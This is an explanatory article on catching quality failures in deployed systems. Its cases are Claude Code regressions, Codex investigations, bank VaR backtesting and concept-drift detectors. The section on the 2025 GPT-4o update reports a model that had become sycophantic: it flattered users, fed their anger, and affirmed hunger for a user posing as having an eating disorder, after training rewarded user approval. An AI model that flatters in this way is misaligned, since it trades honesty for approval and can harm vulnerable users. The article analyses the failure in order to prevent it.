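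| Change | Dates | Effect | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Claude spent less time thinking | Users who kept the default |
| Faulty deletion of old reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Claude forgot why it had made earlier choices | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
| Limits on the length of messages | April 16 to April 20 | Coding quality fell | Users whose tool had the new instructions |

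Anthropic deliberately chose the lower effort setting because at high effort Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results with much less waiting. Anthropic therefore knew about the drop in this case, but misjudged how much users would mind it.

The deletion of old reasoning was a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning so that the model can refer back to why it made earlier edits. To make it cheaper to resume an idle session, engineers meant to clear the older reasoning once, but the program cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working but became forgetful and repetitive. Some users also seem to have reached their usage limits sooner, because the deletions made each request more expensive to process. The faulty code had passed human and automated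 reviews and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated experiments, one of them running only inside Anthropic, made the bug hard to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week.

The length limits were two sentences in the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's request. They told Claude to write no more than 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in its final answer. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations with individual lines of the prompt removed (ablation). One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both models tested, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the limits.

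A drop that small is easy to miss. If a model solves 80 percent of tasks with the old prompt and 77 percent with the new one, and the team tries each prompt on a separate set of 100 tasks, chance typically moves the difference by about 6 points. Reducing that to 1.5 points, half the drop, takes about 1,500 tasks per prompt. Running the same tasks with both prompts takes fewer, because task difficulty then affects both prompts equally. The result also came from one of several evaluations, which makes it weaker evidence than a single planned test. But it appeared in both models, and deleting two sentences is such a small change that Anthropic did not need to be sure.

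Users supplied evidence that Anthropic's own tests had not. The company credits people who sent reports through the tool or posted examples that its engineers could reproduce. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, an outsider, analyzed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 actions by Claude Code and found that it had shifted from studying the code first toward editing it straight away. She measured how Claude worked, so no one had to judge whether each answer was right. The postmortem does not confirm everything in her report, but the symptoms closely match the three causes.

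### Choosing how to split the traffic

Each change to Claude Code would have shown up in a different comparison. A team could detect the deleted reasoning by comparing sessions before and after an hour's pause, and the length limits by comparing versions of the prompt on the same model and tasks. Comparing people who kept medium effort with those who switched to high would be less reliable, since people with harder tasks may be more likely to switch. Assigning the setting at random to a small share of users would avoid that problem.

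The dates alone would have been misleading. When Anthropic restored the higher effort setting on April 7, the deletion bug was still active, so someone with a long, interrupted session could reasonably have concluded that the repair had failed. Anthropic then introduced the length limits six days after it fixed the bug.

*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI systematically tried to separate the causes of similar complaints about Codex, its programming tool, in October 2025. The team linked individual complaints to the exact hardware that had produced the answers, evaluated each type of hardware and each recent version of the program, and looked for features of requests that predicted whether users came back. It found slightly worse results on some older hardware, which it removed, and a bug that made answers switch language mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25 percent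 of sessions. Answers also got worse when Codex repeatedly summarized a long conversation to make room for more, and this happened in a growing share of sessions. The team found no single large fault behind the complaints.

OpenAI's tests missed at least one fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch traces it to a version that OpenAI shipped on October 1. In some setups, the commands that Codex ran did not receive the same settings as the user's own commands. The program gave no obvious error message, and the fault appeared only in release versions on computers configured in certain ways. OpenAI's tests covered the affected version, but probably not on such a computer. Fitch reported the fault in January 2026. Comparing results by version can't reveal a fault if no test machine meets the condition that triggers it.

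This evidence suggests that both Claude episodes were mostly local faults, apart from the deliberate change in effort. Some users suspected that Anthropic was quietly cutting computing costs. The company has an obvious interest in denying this, and told Fortune (2026) that the problems "had specific technical causes". But it also gave dates and mechanisms that outsiders could compare with their own records.

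In both years Anthropic assumed that a drop in quality large enough for users to notice would show up in its evaluations or in its employees' work, and it was wrong both times. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the programmer Mike Hearn had already criticized the company's plan because it relied even more on evaluations. After the second episode, Anthropic changed its approach somewhat by requiring more employees to use the same version as the public and by releasing risky changes gradually. Stratified control charts would probably have caught the routing error in August 2025 and the deletion bug in March 2026 if someone had graded the answers and recorded the server and the length of each pause.

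### An assistant that agreed too much, 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts how one person pretending to have an eating disorder asked for and received affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

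According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model writes responses during training, a set of reward signals scores them, and high-scoring responses become more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

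A small invented example shows how harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight $w$ and the main signal has weight $1-w$, the flattering answer wins when

$$0.6(1-w)+0.9w>0.8(1-w)+0.5w,$$

which happens once $w$ exceeds one third. Let two changes each raise the effective weight of approval by 10 percentage points, starting from 20 percent. Either change alone leaves it at 30 percent, and the honest answer still wins. Both together bring it to 40 percent, and training now favors flattery.

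OpenAI's tests before the release generally looked good, and the small number of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well.

Splitting the A/B results by platform or version would not have helped, because the measure was wrong. It included thumbs-up ratings, which the training had partly aimed to increase. Sycophancy could therefore improve the results, so the warning sign looked like good news, as Zillow's unusually high profits had.

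### Was it a fault or a false premise?

It is reasonable to call this a local fault, because OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy. On this view, the company had the right goal but failed to train or test for it properly. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* agrees and blames lapses in quality control. Users also objected within days, which suggests that their considered opinions were a better guide than their clicks on single answers. OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

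The argument for a failed assumption is that the target, user approval, does not measure what matters. OpenAI treated approval as a sign of quality both in training the model and in deciding to release it. In its second account, it acknowledged that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". If people systematically reward agreement when they are wrong, collecting more ratings only trains the model more precisely to agree. Measuring long-term satisfaction might not fix this either, since a person can be happy for months with an adviser who never contradicts them.

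Restoring the old version could not settle the question, because it removed the new reward signal along with everything else in the update. OpenAI could settle it with an ablation, training otherwise identical versions with different weights on approval and measuring how often each agrees with a mistaken user. If sycophancy rose steadily with the weight, and additional ratings did not reduce it, the premise would be at fault. If sycophancy appeared only when, say, the new memory feature was active, repairing that feature might be enough. Experts could also grade pairs of answers without seeing the users' ratings, to find out whether users prefer the worse answer in particular kinds of conversation.

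OpenAI published no such experiment and called its explanation an early assessment, so the cause in training remains uncertain. The evidence about the release decision is stronger. OpenAI overruled a warning from its testers because users liked the model. That makes sense only if approval is a reliable guide to quality, and this assumption failed. OpenAI later replaced it by deciding to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behavior problems block a release even when the A/B results look good.

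With such a test, the methods for monitoring error rates would have detected the problem quickly. Suppose OpenAI had asked the new model questions in which the user was plainly wrong, set 5 percent as the acceptable rate of agreement, and found that the model agreed 20 percent of the time. The gambler who always bets 2 would have reached 20 units after roughly 23 questions. A control chart of thumbs-down ratings, by contrast, might have shown an improvement.

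## Bank risk models: counting bad days

A trading bank learns its profit or loss every evening, so its risk forecasts are easier to check than a chatbot's answers, which can't be summed up in a single number. Large banks forecast how much they could lose the next day, and since the 1990s their supervisors have had a rule for how many wrong forecasts to tolerate.

Bankers call the forecast value-at-risk, or VaR. A one-day VaR at the 99 percent level is the loss that a bank should exceed on only 1 percent of days. If $L_t$ is the loss on day $t$, then

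$$P(L_t>\mathrm{VaR}_t)=0.01.$$

A bank with a VaR of $20 million expects to lose more than that on two or three of the roughly 250 trading days in a year. VaR does not measure how much more. A day when the loss exceeds VaR is called an exception, and comparing past forecasts with actual results is called backtesting.

### Green, yellow and red

The rule comes from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors whose standards have no legal force until member countries write them into law. The committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) applies to banks that use their own models to calculate their capital, the money they must have available to absorb losses. Each quarter the bank counts its exceptions over the past 250 trading days. Up to four exceptions put the bank in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow, and ten or more in the red.

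If exceptions are independent and each day has a probability $p$ of producing one, the chance of exactly $k$ in a year is

$$\binom{250}{k}p^k(1-p)^{250-k}.$$

Adding up these probabilities shows how often models of different quality land in each zone.

| Share of days VaR really covers | Average exceptions | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
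| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A sound model therefore leaves the green zone in about 11 percent of years, and a model that covers only 97 percent of days stays in the green zone in about 13 percent of years. If profits and losses follow a normal distribution, the weaker model's VaR is 1.88 standard deviations and would have to rise by nearly a quarter, to 2.33, to cover 99 percent of days.

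The Committee concluded that no single cutoff would reliably separate good models from bad ones, so it made the penalty grow with the number of exceptions. Five exceptions are only 1.6 times as probable under 97 percent coverage as under 99 percent, while ten are more than 400 times as probable. The original rule based a bank's capital requirement on three times its VaR, and the multiplier rose to 3.4 at five exceptions, 3.85 at nine and 4 at ten. A bank in the yellow zone could avoid the increase only by showing that its model was sound, so supervisors could demand more capital before they knew whether the model was broken.

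### What counts as an excuse

The Committee also told banks to record an explanation for each exception. Its list of possible causes covers all four readings of an anomaly. It includes local faults, such as an overseas office reporting its positions incorrectly or a computer dividing by 250 instead of 225. It also includes chance, changes in how much markets move and how closely they move together, and a model that lacks a relevant input, such as the gap between two interest rates.

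Some exceptions occur because VaR assumes that the bank's positions stay the same for a day, while traders keep buying and selling. Fees can also hide an exception. If a bank loses $21 million on its positions and earns $2 million in fees, its net loss is $19 million, which is within a VaR of $20 million. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, the current version of the rule, therefore leaves out fees. It requires banks to backtest VaR against both their actual results and the results they would have had with unchanged positions, and uses the larger number of exceptions.

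The 1996 text treats errors in a model's basic integrity, such as the wrong divisor, as potentially the most serious. It treats a sudden burst of volatility more leniently, on the grounds that nearly all models may fail to predict one. This ranking makes sense for a penalty meant to encourage repairs. But every VaR model assumes that past markets are a guide to tomorrow's, and the Committee acknowledged that no such model is immune when that assumption fails. The rule can therefore penalize a repairable bug more heavily than the failure of an assumption that all the banks share.

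### Four exceptions in a row

A count of exceptions doesn't show when they happened. Suppose two banks each have four exceptions in a year, Bank A's months apart and Bank B's on four consecutive days. Both banks are in the green zone, but Bank B's model probably failed to adjust when its market changed. If four exceptions fell at random among 250 days, all four would be consecutive only about once in 640,000 such years.

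The econometrician Peter Christoffersen published a test for this kind of clustering in 1998. It compares the chance of an exception after a quiet day, $\pi_0$, with the chance after another exception, $\pi_1$. If exceptions are independent, the two are equal, and a single chance $\pi$ describes every day. The test statistic is

$$LR=2\ln\frac{L(\hat\pi_0,\hat\pi_1)}{L(\hat\pi)},$$

where $L$ is the probability of the observed sequence and the hats mark the values that fit it best. In a long record of independent exceptions, $LR$ exceeds 3.84 about 5 percent of the time.

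| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions after a quiet day | 4 of 245 | 1 of 245 |
| Exceptions after an exception | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| $LR$ | 0.13 | 23.5 |

The cutoff is only a rough guide with so few exceptions, but Bank B is far beyond it. The test also compares each day only with the day before, so a third bank with exceptions on Monday, Wednesday, Friday and the following Tuesday would score the same 0.13 as Bank A.

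Clustering also makes the zones less reliable, because their probabilities assume that exceptions are independent. A model whose exceptions always came in runs of five, with one run every 500 trading days on average, would cover exactly 99 percent of days in the long run. But it would leave the green zone in about 39 percent of years and reach the red zone in about 9 percent.

### The 25-sigma days of August 2007

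A count also leaves out the size of each loss. In August 2007 Goldman Sachs said its Global Equity Opportunities hedge fund had lost 27 percent of its value since the start of the year. The bank's finance chief, David Viniar, blamed "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". He was talking about a fund, so this was not a backtest of the bank's VaR. But under a normal distribution, a 25-standard-deviation loss is almost eleven times a 99 percent VaR, and a bank that suffered three such losses in an otherwise quiet year would still be in the green zone. Under the 1996 text, supervisors should worry more about losses far above VaR, but the zone depends only on how many losses exceed it.

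Commentators at the time described a 25-sigma move as a once-in-100,000-years event. In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated how rare such losses would actually be under a normal distribution. A loss of 5 sigma or more should occur on one trading day in about 14,000 years, and one of 8 sigma less than once in the history of the universe. For 25 sigma, the average wait is $1.3\times10^{135}$ years.

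One observation is seldom enough to reject a model, but the loss in the 1998 collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was, as Nassim Taleb argues in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020). At least two of the fund's partners called the loss a "10 sigma" event and so not their fault. Taleb replies that when a measurement is absurd, the ruler is the more likely source of the error, and he uses Bayes' rule to compare the normal distribution with a fat-tailed one, in which extreme events are much more common.

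A Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom is a convenient fat-tailed alternative to the normal distribution. When the two have the same standard deviation, they give very different waiting times for a loss of at least a given size.

| Loss | Normal distribution | Fat-tailed rival |
|---|---|---|
| 3 sigma | 3 years | 7 months |
| 10 sigma | $5\times10^{20}$ years | 19 years |
| 25 sigma | $1.3\times10^{135}$ years | about 300 years |

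Suppose an investor thinks the rival has a one-in-a-million chance of being right. After a single 10-sigma loss, the odds in the rival's favor are more than 27 trillion to 1.

But Bayes' rule can only compare the explanations someone has put into it. The fat-tailed rival in the table makes the loss about 133 orders of magnitude more likely, which brings it to a believable once in 300 years. Dowd and colleagues are therefore too quick to dismiss fat tails as "true but irrelevant" on the grounds that making the event a hundred orders of magnitude more likely would still leave it practically impossible. The rival still can't explain Viniar's "several days in a row". If days were independent, it would produce two such losses on consecutive days only about once in 22 million years.

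Volatility might instead have risen to ten times the model's estimate. A 25-sigma loss would then be a 2.5-sigma loss, which a normal distribution produces about once in 160 days. Or many funds might have held the same shares and sold them at the same time. A bank that believes in fat tails should always hold more capital, one that believes volatility rose should update its estimates faster, and one that blames crowded trades should find out who else owns its positions. The loss shows that the normal distribution and the model's volatility estimate can't both be right, but not what should replace them. Viniar said the experience "makes you reassess how big the extreme moves can be".

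A control chart of daily losses, with limits at three standard deviations, would have raised an alarm on the first of those days. A count of exceptions would have left the green zone only after five bad days. Neither method could have shown which of the three explanations was right.

### Excusing the exceptions of March 2020

When the pandemic reached financial markets in March 2020, prices swung far more than VaR models based on the previous year's data had forecast, and banks recorded many exceptions. In April the European Central Bank temporarily lowered the part of the capital multiplier that it sets by judgment, to offset the increases that exceptions had triggered. In June the EU changed its law to let supervisors disregard exceptions from 2020 and 2021 that did not result from deficiencies in a bank's model.

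The 1996 text already contained an argument for doing this. It describes a "major regime shift" in which a bank suffers many exceptions for one reason, so that ten of them are weaker evidence than ten separate incidents. A second, practical argument is that a VaR model's forecasts rise as volatile days enter its data. If VaR doubles while the multiplier goes from 3 to 4, the capital requirement becomes 2.7 times as large, and banks may respond by selling assets into a falling market.

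The same text says that supervisors should accept this excuse only in the most extraordinary circumstances. Capital exists to absorb losses on days like those of March 2020, and a backtest that leaves out such days mostly checks the model in calm markets. The legal condition also depends on what counts as a deficiency. If failing to foresee a jump in volatility does not count, a market shock can hardly ever reveal one. Exceptions at rival banks do not clear a bank's model either, because all the banks may have relied on the same false assumption.

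Delaying the capital increase was reasonable, but removing the exceptions from the assessment of the model is harder to defend. A bank can test its excuse by rerunning the backtest with volatility estimates that adjust faster. If most of the exceptions disappear, the model adjusted too slowly and needs repair. If they remain, either the shock was too sudden for any such update to catch or another part of the model is wrong.

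Exceptions have since surged again, more than doubling at US banks in the volatile third quarter of 2026, according to *Bank of America, Goldman hit with higher VAR capital multipliers* (Buttle, 2026).

### Checking the model without waiting for a crash

The financial crisis of 2007–08 showed that trading banks had too little capital to absorb their losses. Regulators responded with the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, a set of rules that kept the count of bad days and added a profit-and-loss attribution test to examine how a model is built. The test applies to each trading desk, a group of traders who run one line of business.

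The test compares two versions of a desk's daily profit or loss, both assuming that yesterday's positions stayed the same. One uses the bank's full pricing systems, and the other uses only the market factors and pricing methods in the risk model. Both start from what markets actually did that day, so an unpredicted crash does not by itself make them differ, but an input missing from the risk model does. Suppose a desk owns corporate bonds and has hedged them against changes in government interest rates. If its risk model leaves out the extra interest that companies pay, the model will show a profit near zero on days when the desk made or lost money.

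The bank compares the two series over 250 days in two ways. The Spearman correlation measures how closely the two series agree when each ranks the days from worst to best, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic compares the share of days at or below each possible profit or loss $x$ in the two series and takes the largest difference. The order of the days doesn't affect it.

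| Zone | Spearman correlation | Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Green | above 0.80 | and below 0.09 |
| Red | below 0.70 | or above 0.12 |

Anything in between is amber. Under the Basel standard, a desk in the red zone must stop using its own model for capital and switch to the standardized approach, a formula that regulators set.

The bank needs both measures. If the risk model's profit or loss is exactly half the true figure every day, the rankings agree perfectly, but with normally distributed results the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is about 0.16, well into the red zone. If the model's figures are only 20 percent too small, the statistic is about 0.05 and the desk will usually pass. Its VaR would then also be 20 percent too small and would cover about 97 percent of days. A bank-wide count of exceptions would usually put such a model in the yellow or red zone within a year.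 But a single desk fails the count at the 99 percent level only with more than 12 exceptions, so a desk with 97 percent coverage would pass that part of the rule in 96 percent of years.

A good model can also fail the attribution test. Suppose a desk typically makes or loses $1 million a day, and its risk model misses by about $10,000. The correlation is almost perfect. If the desk then hedges so well that the model's own figure typically moves by only $10,000 a day, the same error is as large as the moves themselves. The Spearman correlation drops to about 0.69, which puts the desk in the red zone even though it has become much safer.

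Regulators have noticed such problems. In June 2026 the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) made the test a monitoring tool from 2027 to 2029, because desks had failed it for reasons that may have been unrelated to flaws in their models. That month, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) proposed a similar three-year period starting in January 2028, when its rules for internal models take effect. The PRA's *CP9/26* (2026) mentions banks' doubts about whether the test can distinguish good models from bad ones, and about the Spearman correlation in particular.

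American regulators published a new proposal in March 2026. At the end of July, ISDA (2026), a derivatives trade association, was still seeking changes before a final rule. According to *The Basel endgame*, an analysis by the risk software vendor ActiveViam, the proposal drops the Spearman correlation and makes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test non-binding for three years.

Many banks may never take the attribution test. The PRA found that a "surprisingly small number" of firms planned to use internal models under the new rules. Wood (2026), in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*, reported that Bank of Montreal and UBS, which are already subject to the rules, had chosen the standardized approach. Wilkes (2026), in *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say*, reported that risk managers expected the reforms to increase the use of internal models only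 slightly. Desks on the standardized approach don't take the test, so their supervisors don't get the evidence it would have provided about the desks' own risk models.

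## Concept drift: when the world the model learned has changed

Newer data could partly fix the problem banks had in March 2020, because a VaR model raises its forecasts once volatile days enter its history. Machine-learning researchers have built many detectors for this kind of drift. Some compare a model's answers with the correct labels, but many models' labels arrive months late or never, so other detectors use only the incoming data.

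### Three kinds of drift

Drift can change how often each model input $X$ occurs, $P(X)$; how often each label $Y$ occurs, $P(Y)$; or how the label depends on the input, $P(Y\mid X)$.

A change in $P(X)$ is input drift. For example, a music-streaming service might use a model to predict which subscribers will cancel. An advertising campaign then brings in thousands of students, who cancel as often as earlier students with the same listening habits. The pattern the model learned still holds, but its overall accuracy may rise or fall, depending on how well the model predicts cancellations among students.

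Label drift is a change in $P(Y)$ while the inputs typical of each label stay the same. Suppose 80 percent of flu patients have a fever, and 10 percent of other patients do. If 5 percent of all patients have flu, a feverish patient has a 30 percent chance of having it. If an epidemic raises that share to 20 percent and the fever rates stay the same, the chance rises to 67 percent. A model trained on summer patients, when flu is rare, will therefore miss many winter cases.

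Concept drift is a change in $P(Y\mid X)$. It occurs, for example, when the streaming service raises its price and people who listen for two hours a day, who used to stay, begin to cancel. Label drift usually changes $P(Y\mid X)$ too, as the flu example shows. A team that knows the new frequency of flu can correct for that change with Bayes' rule, but there is no equally simple correction for the effect of the price rise.

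The right response to drift depends on whether the change is sudden, gradual or recurring. After a sudden change, such as a price rise, old data can mislead, and the team may want to discard them. During a gradual change, such as a slow shift in musical taste, the team can give recent data more weight. If the change recurs, as when many people cancel every January, discarding old data is a mistake, because data from last January are the best guide to next January. Adding the month as an input may remove the drift altogether.

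### Two detectors that use labels

DDM, short for drift detection method, dates from 2004 and works like a control chart that sets its own baseline. After $i$ labeled decisions, the model's error rate is $p_i$, with a standard deviation of

$$s_i=\sqrt{\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{i}}.$$

The program remembers the values $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$ from the moment when $p_i+s_i$ was lowest. It then applies two limits.

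1. When $p_i+s_i$ reaches $p_{\min}+2s_{\min}$, it issues a warning and starts saving new cases.
2. When $p_i+s_i$ reaches $p_{\min}+3s_{\min}$, it declares drift. A new model learns from the saved cases, and the count starts again.

If the error rate falls back below the warning level first, the program throws the saved cases away.

If a model has made 1,000 decisions with 4 percent errors and its error rate then jumps to 10 percent, the warning comes on average about 115 decisions after the jump and the alarm about 260 after it. The new model therefore starts with the roughly 145 cases in between. Unlike on a control chart, the three standard deviations here don't imply a known false-alarm rate, because the baseline is the model's lowest error rate so far, which is partly luck, and the program checks again after every decision.

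ADWIN, or adaptive windowing, followed in 2007. It keeps a window of recent results and looks for a point at which the window splits into two parts that differ too much:

1. Add the newest result to the window.
2. Split the window into an older part with $n_0$ results and a newer part with $n_1$, and compare their average error rates.
3. If the averages differ by more than a threshold $\epsilon$, drop the oldest results and check again.
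4. Repeat for other split points.

The usual threshold is

$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}\,\sigma^2\ln\frac{2}{\delta'}}+\frac{2}{3m}\ln\frac{2}{\delta'},\qquad \frac1m=\frac1{n_0}+\frac1{n_1},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the results in the window. The team chooses $\delta$, which sets how readily the program raises false alarms, and $\delta'=\delta/\ln(n_0+n_1)$ makes some allowance for the many splits. This threshold is an approximation. A stricter version guarantees a bound on false alarms, but with 1,000 decisions on each side of the split it would still miss a rise from 4 to 10 percent.

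With $\delta=0.05$, the two detectors respond very differently to a long record of good performance.

| Decisions at 4% before the jump to 10% | Delay with DDM | Delay with ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 260 | about 390 |
| 10,000 | about 700 | about 250 |

DDM averages all results since its last restart, so after a long good record, new errors change the average slowly. ADWIN compares new results with old ones, and a larger old sample makes the comparison more precise. The delays are for average runs, and delays in individual runs vary widely.

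Checking every split takes a lot of computation, so the software library Menelaus checks only certain ones. *Scalable Detection of Concept Drifts on Data Streams with Parallel Adaptive Windowing*, by Grulich, Saitenmacher and colleagues, speeds up the method by running parts of it in parallel. Both detectors also discard old data, so if last winter's pattern returns, a model trained only on the remaining data has to learn it again.

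### Detectors that use only inputs

DDM and ADWIN, like the betting tests, need labels, and these can arrive late. A bank may learn of a fraud only when a customer disputes the payment, and of a loan default only months after lending the money (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026, *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*). *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, describes the common substitute, which is to watch for drift in a model's inputs and predictions and treat that drift as a sign of how well the model is performing.

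The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares old and new cases on one input at a time. Its statistic, $D$, is the largest gap between the share of old cases and the share of new cases at or below the same value. If 40 percent of a service's old customers were under 30 and 55 percent of its new ones are, $D$ is at least 0.15. With plenty of old data, the cutoff for a 5 percent false-alarm rate is about $1.36/\sqrt n$ for a new batch of $n$ cases. That is 0.19 for 50 cases and 0.06 for 500, so a $D$ of 0.15 would trigger an alarm only in the larger batch.

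Lenders often use the population stability index, or PSI, instead. They sort an input into bins, usually ten with equal shares of the old data, and calculate

$$\mathrm{PSI}=\sum_b (q_b-p_b)\ln\frac{q_b}{p_b},$$

where $p_b$ and $q_b$ are the old and new shares in bin $b$. If five bins grow from 10 to 15 percent and the other five shrink to 5 percent, the index is 0.27. A common rule is to raise an alarm above 0.2, whatever the size of the batch.

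Kernel tests compare all inputs together. A kernel $k(x,y)$ scores how similar two cases are, and it falls toward zero as they get further apart. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, is the square root of

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb E\,k(x,x')+\mathbb E\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb E\,k(x,y),$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are old cases and $y$ and $y'$ new ones. If the two groups come from the same distribution, cases are as similar across groups as within them, and the result is near zero. To set the cutoff, a program mixes the groups, divides them at random many times and records how large the discrepancy gets by chance.

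### Thirty days without drift

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured how often such detectors raise false alarms in daily use. Singh drew a random batch each day for 30 days from about 30,000 census records with 14 features (the Adult Income dataset). Every alarm was false because all the batches came from the same records. Besides the three detectors above, Singh tested LSDD, which estimates the squared difference between the old and new distributions, and adversarial validation, which trains a classifier to tell old cases from new ones and raises an alarm if the classifier does noticeably better than chance. The table gives the average number of alarm days out of 30.

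| Cases per day | PSI | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | MMD | LSDD | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 29 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 500 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |

Small batches inflate the stability index. With ten equal bins and no drift, the index averages about $9/n$, which is 0.18 for 50 cases, close to the alarm threshold of 0.2. Any one feature would exceed the threshold about 35 percent of the time, and at least one of 14 independent features nearly always would. By the same reasoning, we would expect only about seven alarm days with 100 cases, but Singh counted 29. Rare values may explain the rest. If a bin holds 2 percent of the old data and none of the new batch, the logarithm in the index is infinite. Software that replaces the zero with 0.01 percent adds 0.1 to the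 index for that bin alone.

Singh also gradually raised the ages of people in the data, by 5 to 20 years. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did best, raising an alarm on up to 90 percent of the days with drift. Adversarial validation reached 46 percent at most, and only for the larger shifts. The kernel test, with its default settings, almost never detected anything, so its low count of false alarms is not evidence that it works well.

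One possible reason is scale. The census data include a weighting column with values in the hundreds of thousands, so unless someone rescales the columns, a 20-year age difference hardly changes the distance between two people. Some settings also probably did not work as Singh intended. The test seems to have been stricter than its stated 5 percent level, at which it should have raised about 75 false alarms over the 1,500 days he simulated. It raised 9. Singh also writes that a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the level to allow for multiple tests, greatly reduced false alarms, but his counts are identical with and without it.

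The study used one dataset and five random seeds. It changed only one feature, which favors a test that examines features one by one. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would miss a change in the relationship between age and income if each kept its own distribution, while a well-tuned kernel test could find it. The stability index result is the most useful in practice, because a team can check it in an afternoon by drawing batches from its own old data.

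### From any change to a harmful one

More data prevents false alarms from the stability index but makes significance tests too sensitive. Heinrichs (2023), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Models*, points out that with enough data a test will detect any change, however small, such as a fall in accuracy from 95 to 94.9 percent. With about 430,000 labeled decisions, that fall would be three standard deviations from the baseline, though hardly anyone would replace a model because of it.

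He therefore tests whether quality has moved by more than a tolerance $\Delta$ that the team sets in advance. If $\mu(t)$ is the model's quality at time $t$ and $g$ is the baseline, the alarm requires convincing evidence that

$$|\mu(t)-g|>\Delta.$$

The program smooths the measured quality over time and raises an alarm when the estimate differs from the baseline by more than the tolerance $\Delta$ plus a margin for chance. The margin accounts for repeated checks and for errors that depend on one another. With a baseline of 95 percent and a tolerance of one point, an estimate of 93.8 percent triggers an alarm only if the margin is below 0.2 points. Unexplained improvements also trigger an alarm, which would have been useful to Zillow in the summer of 2021.

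*Concept Drift Detection Through Resampling* defines concept drift as a change in the model's prediction loss. This definition excludes changes that don't harm the model's predictions, but detecting drift then requires labels.

### Stretching a few labels

A team that can't label everything can usually label something. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few correct labels with many guesses from a second model. Their estimate of the deployed model's error rate is, in its simplest form,

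$$\hat R=\underbrace{\tilde R_{\text{unlabeled}}}_{\text{guessed labels}}+\underbrace{\hat R_{\text{labeled}}-\tilde R_{\text{labeled}}}_{\text{correction}}.$$

For example, based on the second model's guesses, the deployed model's error rate is 6 percent on 1,500 unlabeled cases and 7 percent on 100 cases that also have correct labels. The true rate on those 100 cases is 10 percent, so the guesses gave a rate 3 points too low. Adding 3 points to the 6 percent gives an estimate of 9 percent.

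This estimate is right on average even if the second model's predictions are poor. Good predictions make it more precise, because the correction then varies less than the error rate itself. Poor predictions can add noise, so the full method uses past data to set their weight.

The monitor raises an alarm when a lower bound on the average error rate since deployment exceeds an upper bound on the original error rate plus the tolerance. In one test, the researchers gradually added noise to photographs and gave the monitor one labeled and 15 unlabeled images at each step. The true average error rate crossed the limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760 and a monitor using only the labels at about step 800, while a method without labels raised none before the test ended. In another test, a language model answered increasingly hard questions. Its average error rate crossed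 the limit at step 280, and the new method raised an alarm at about step 500 and the labels-only monitor at about step 530.

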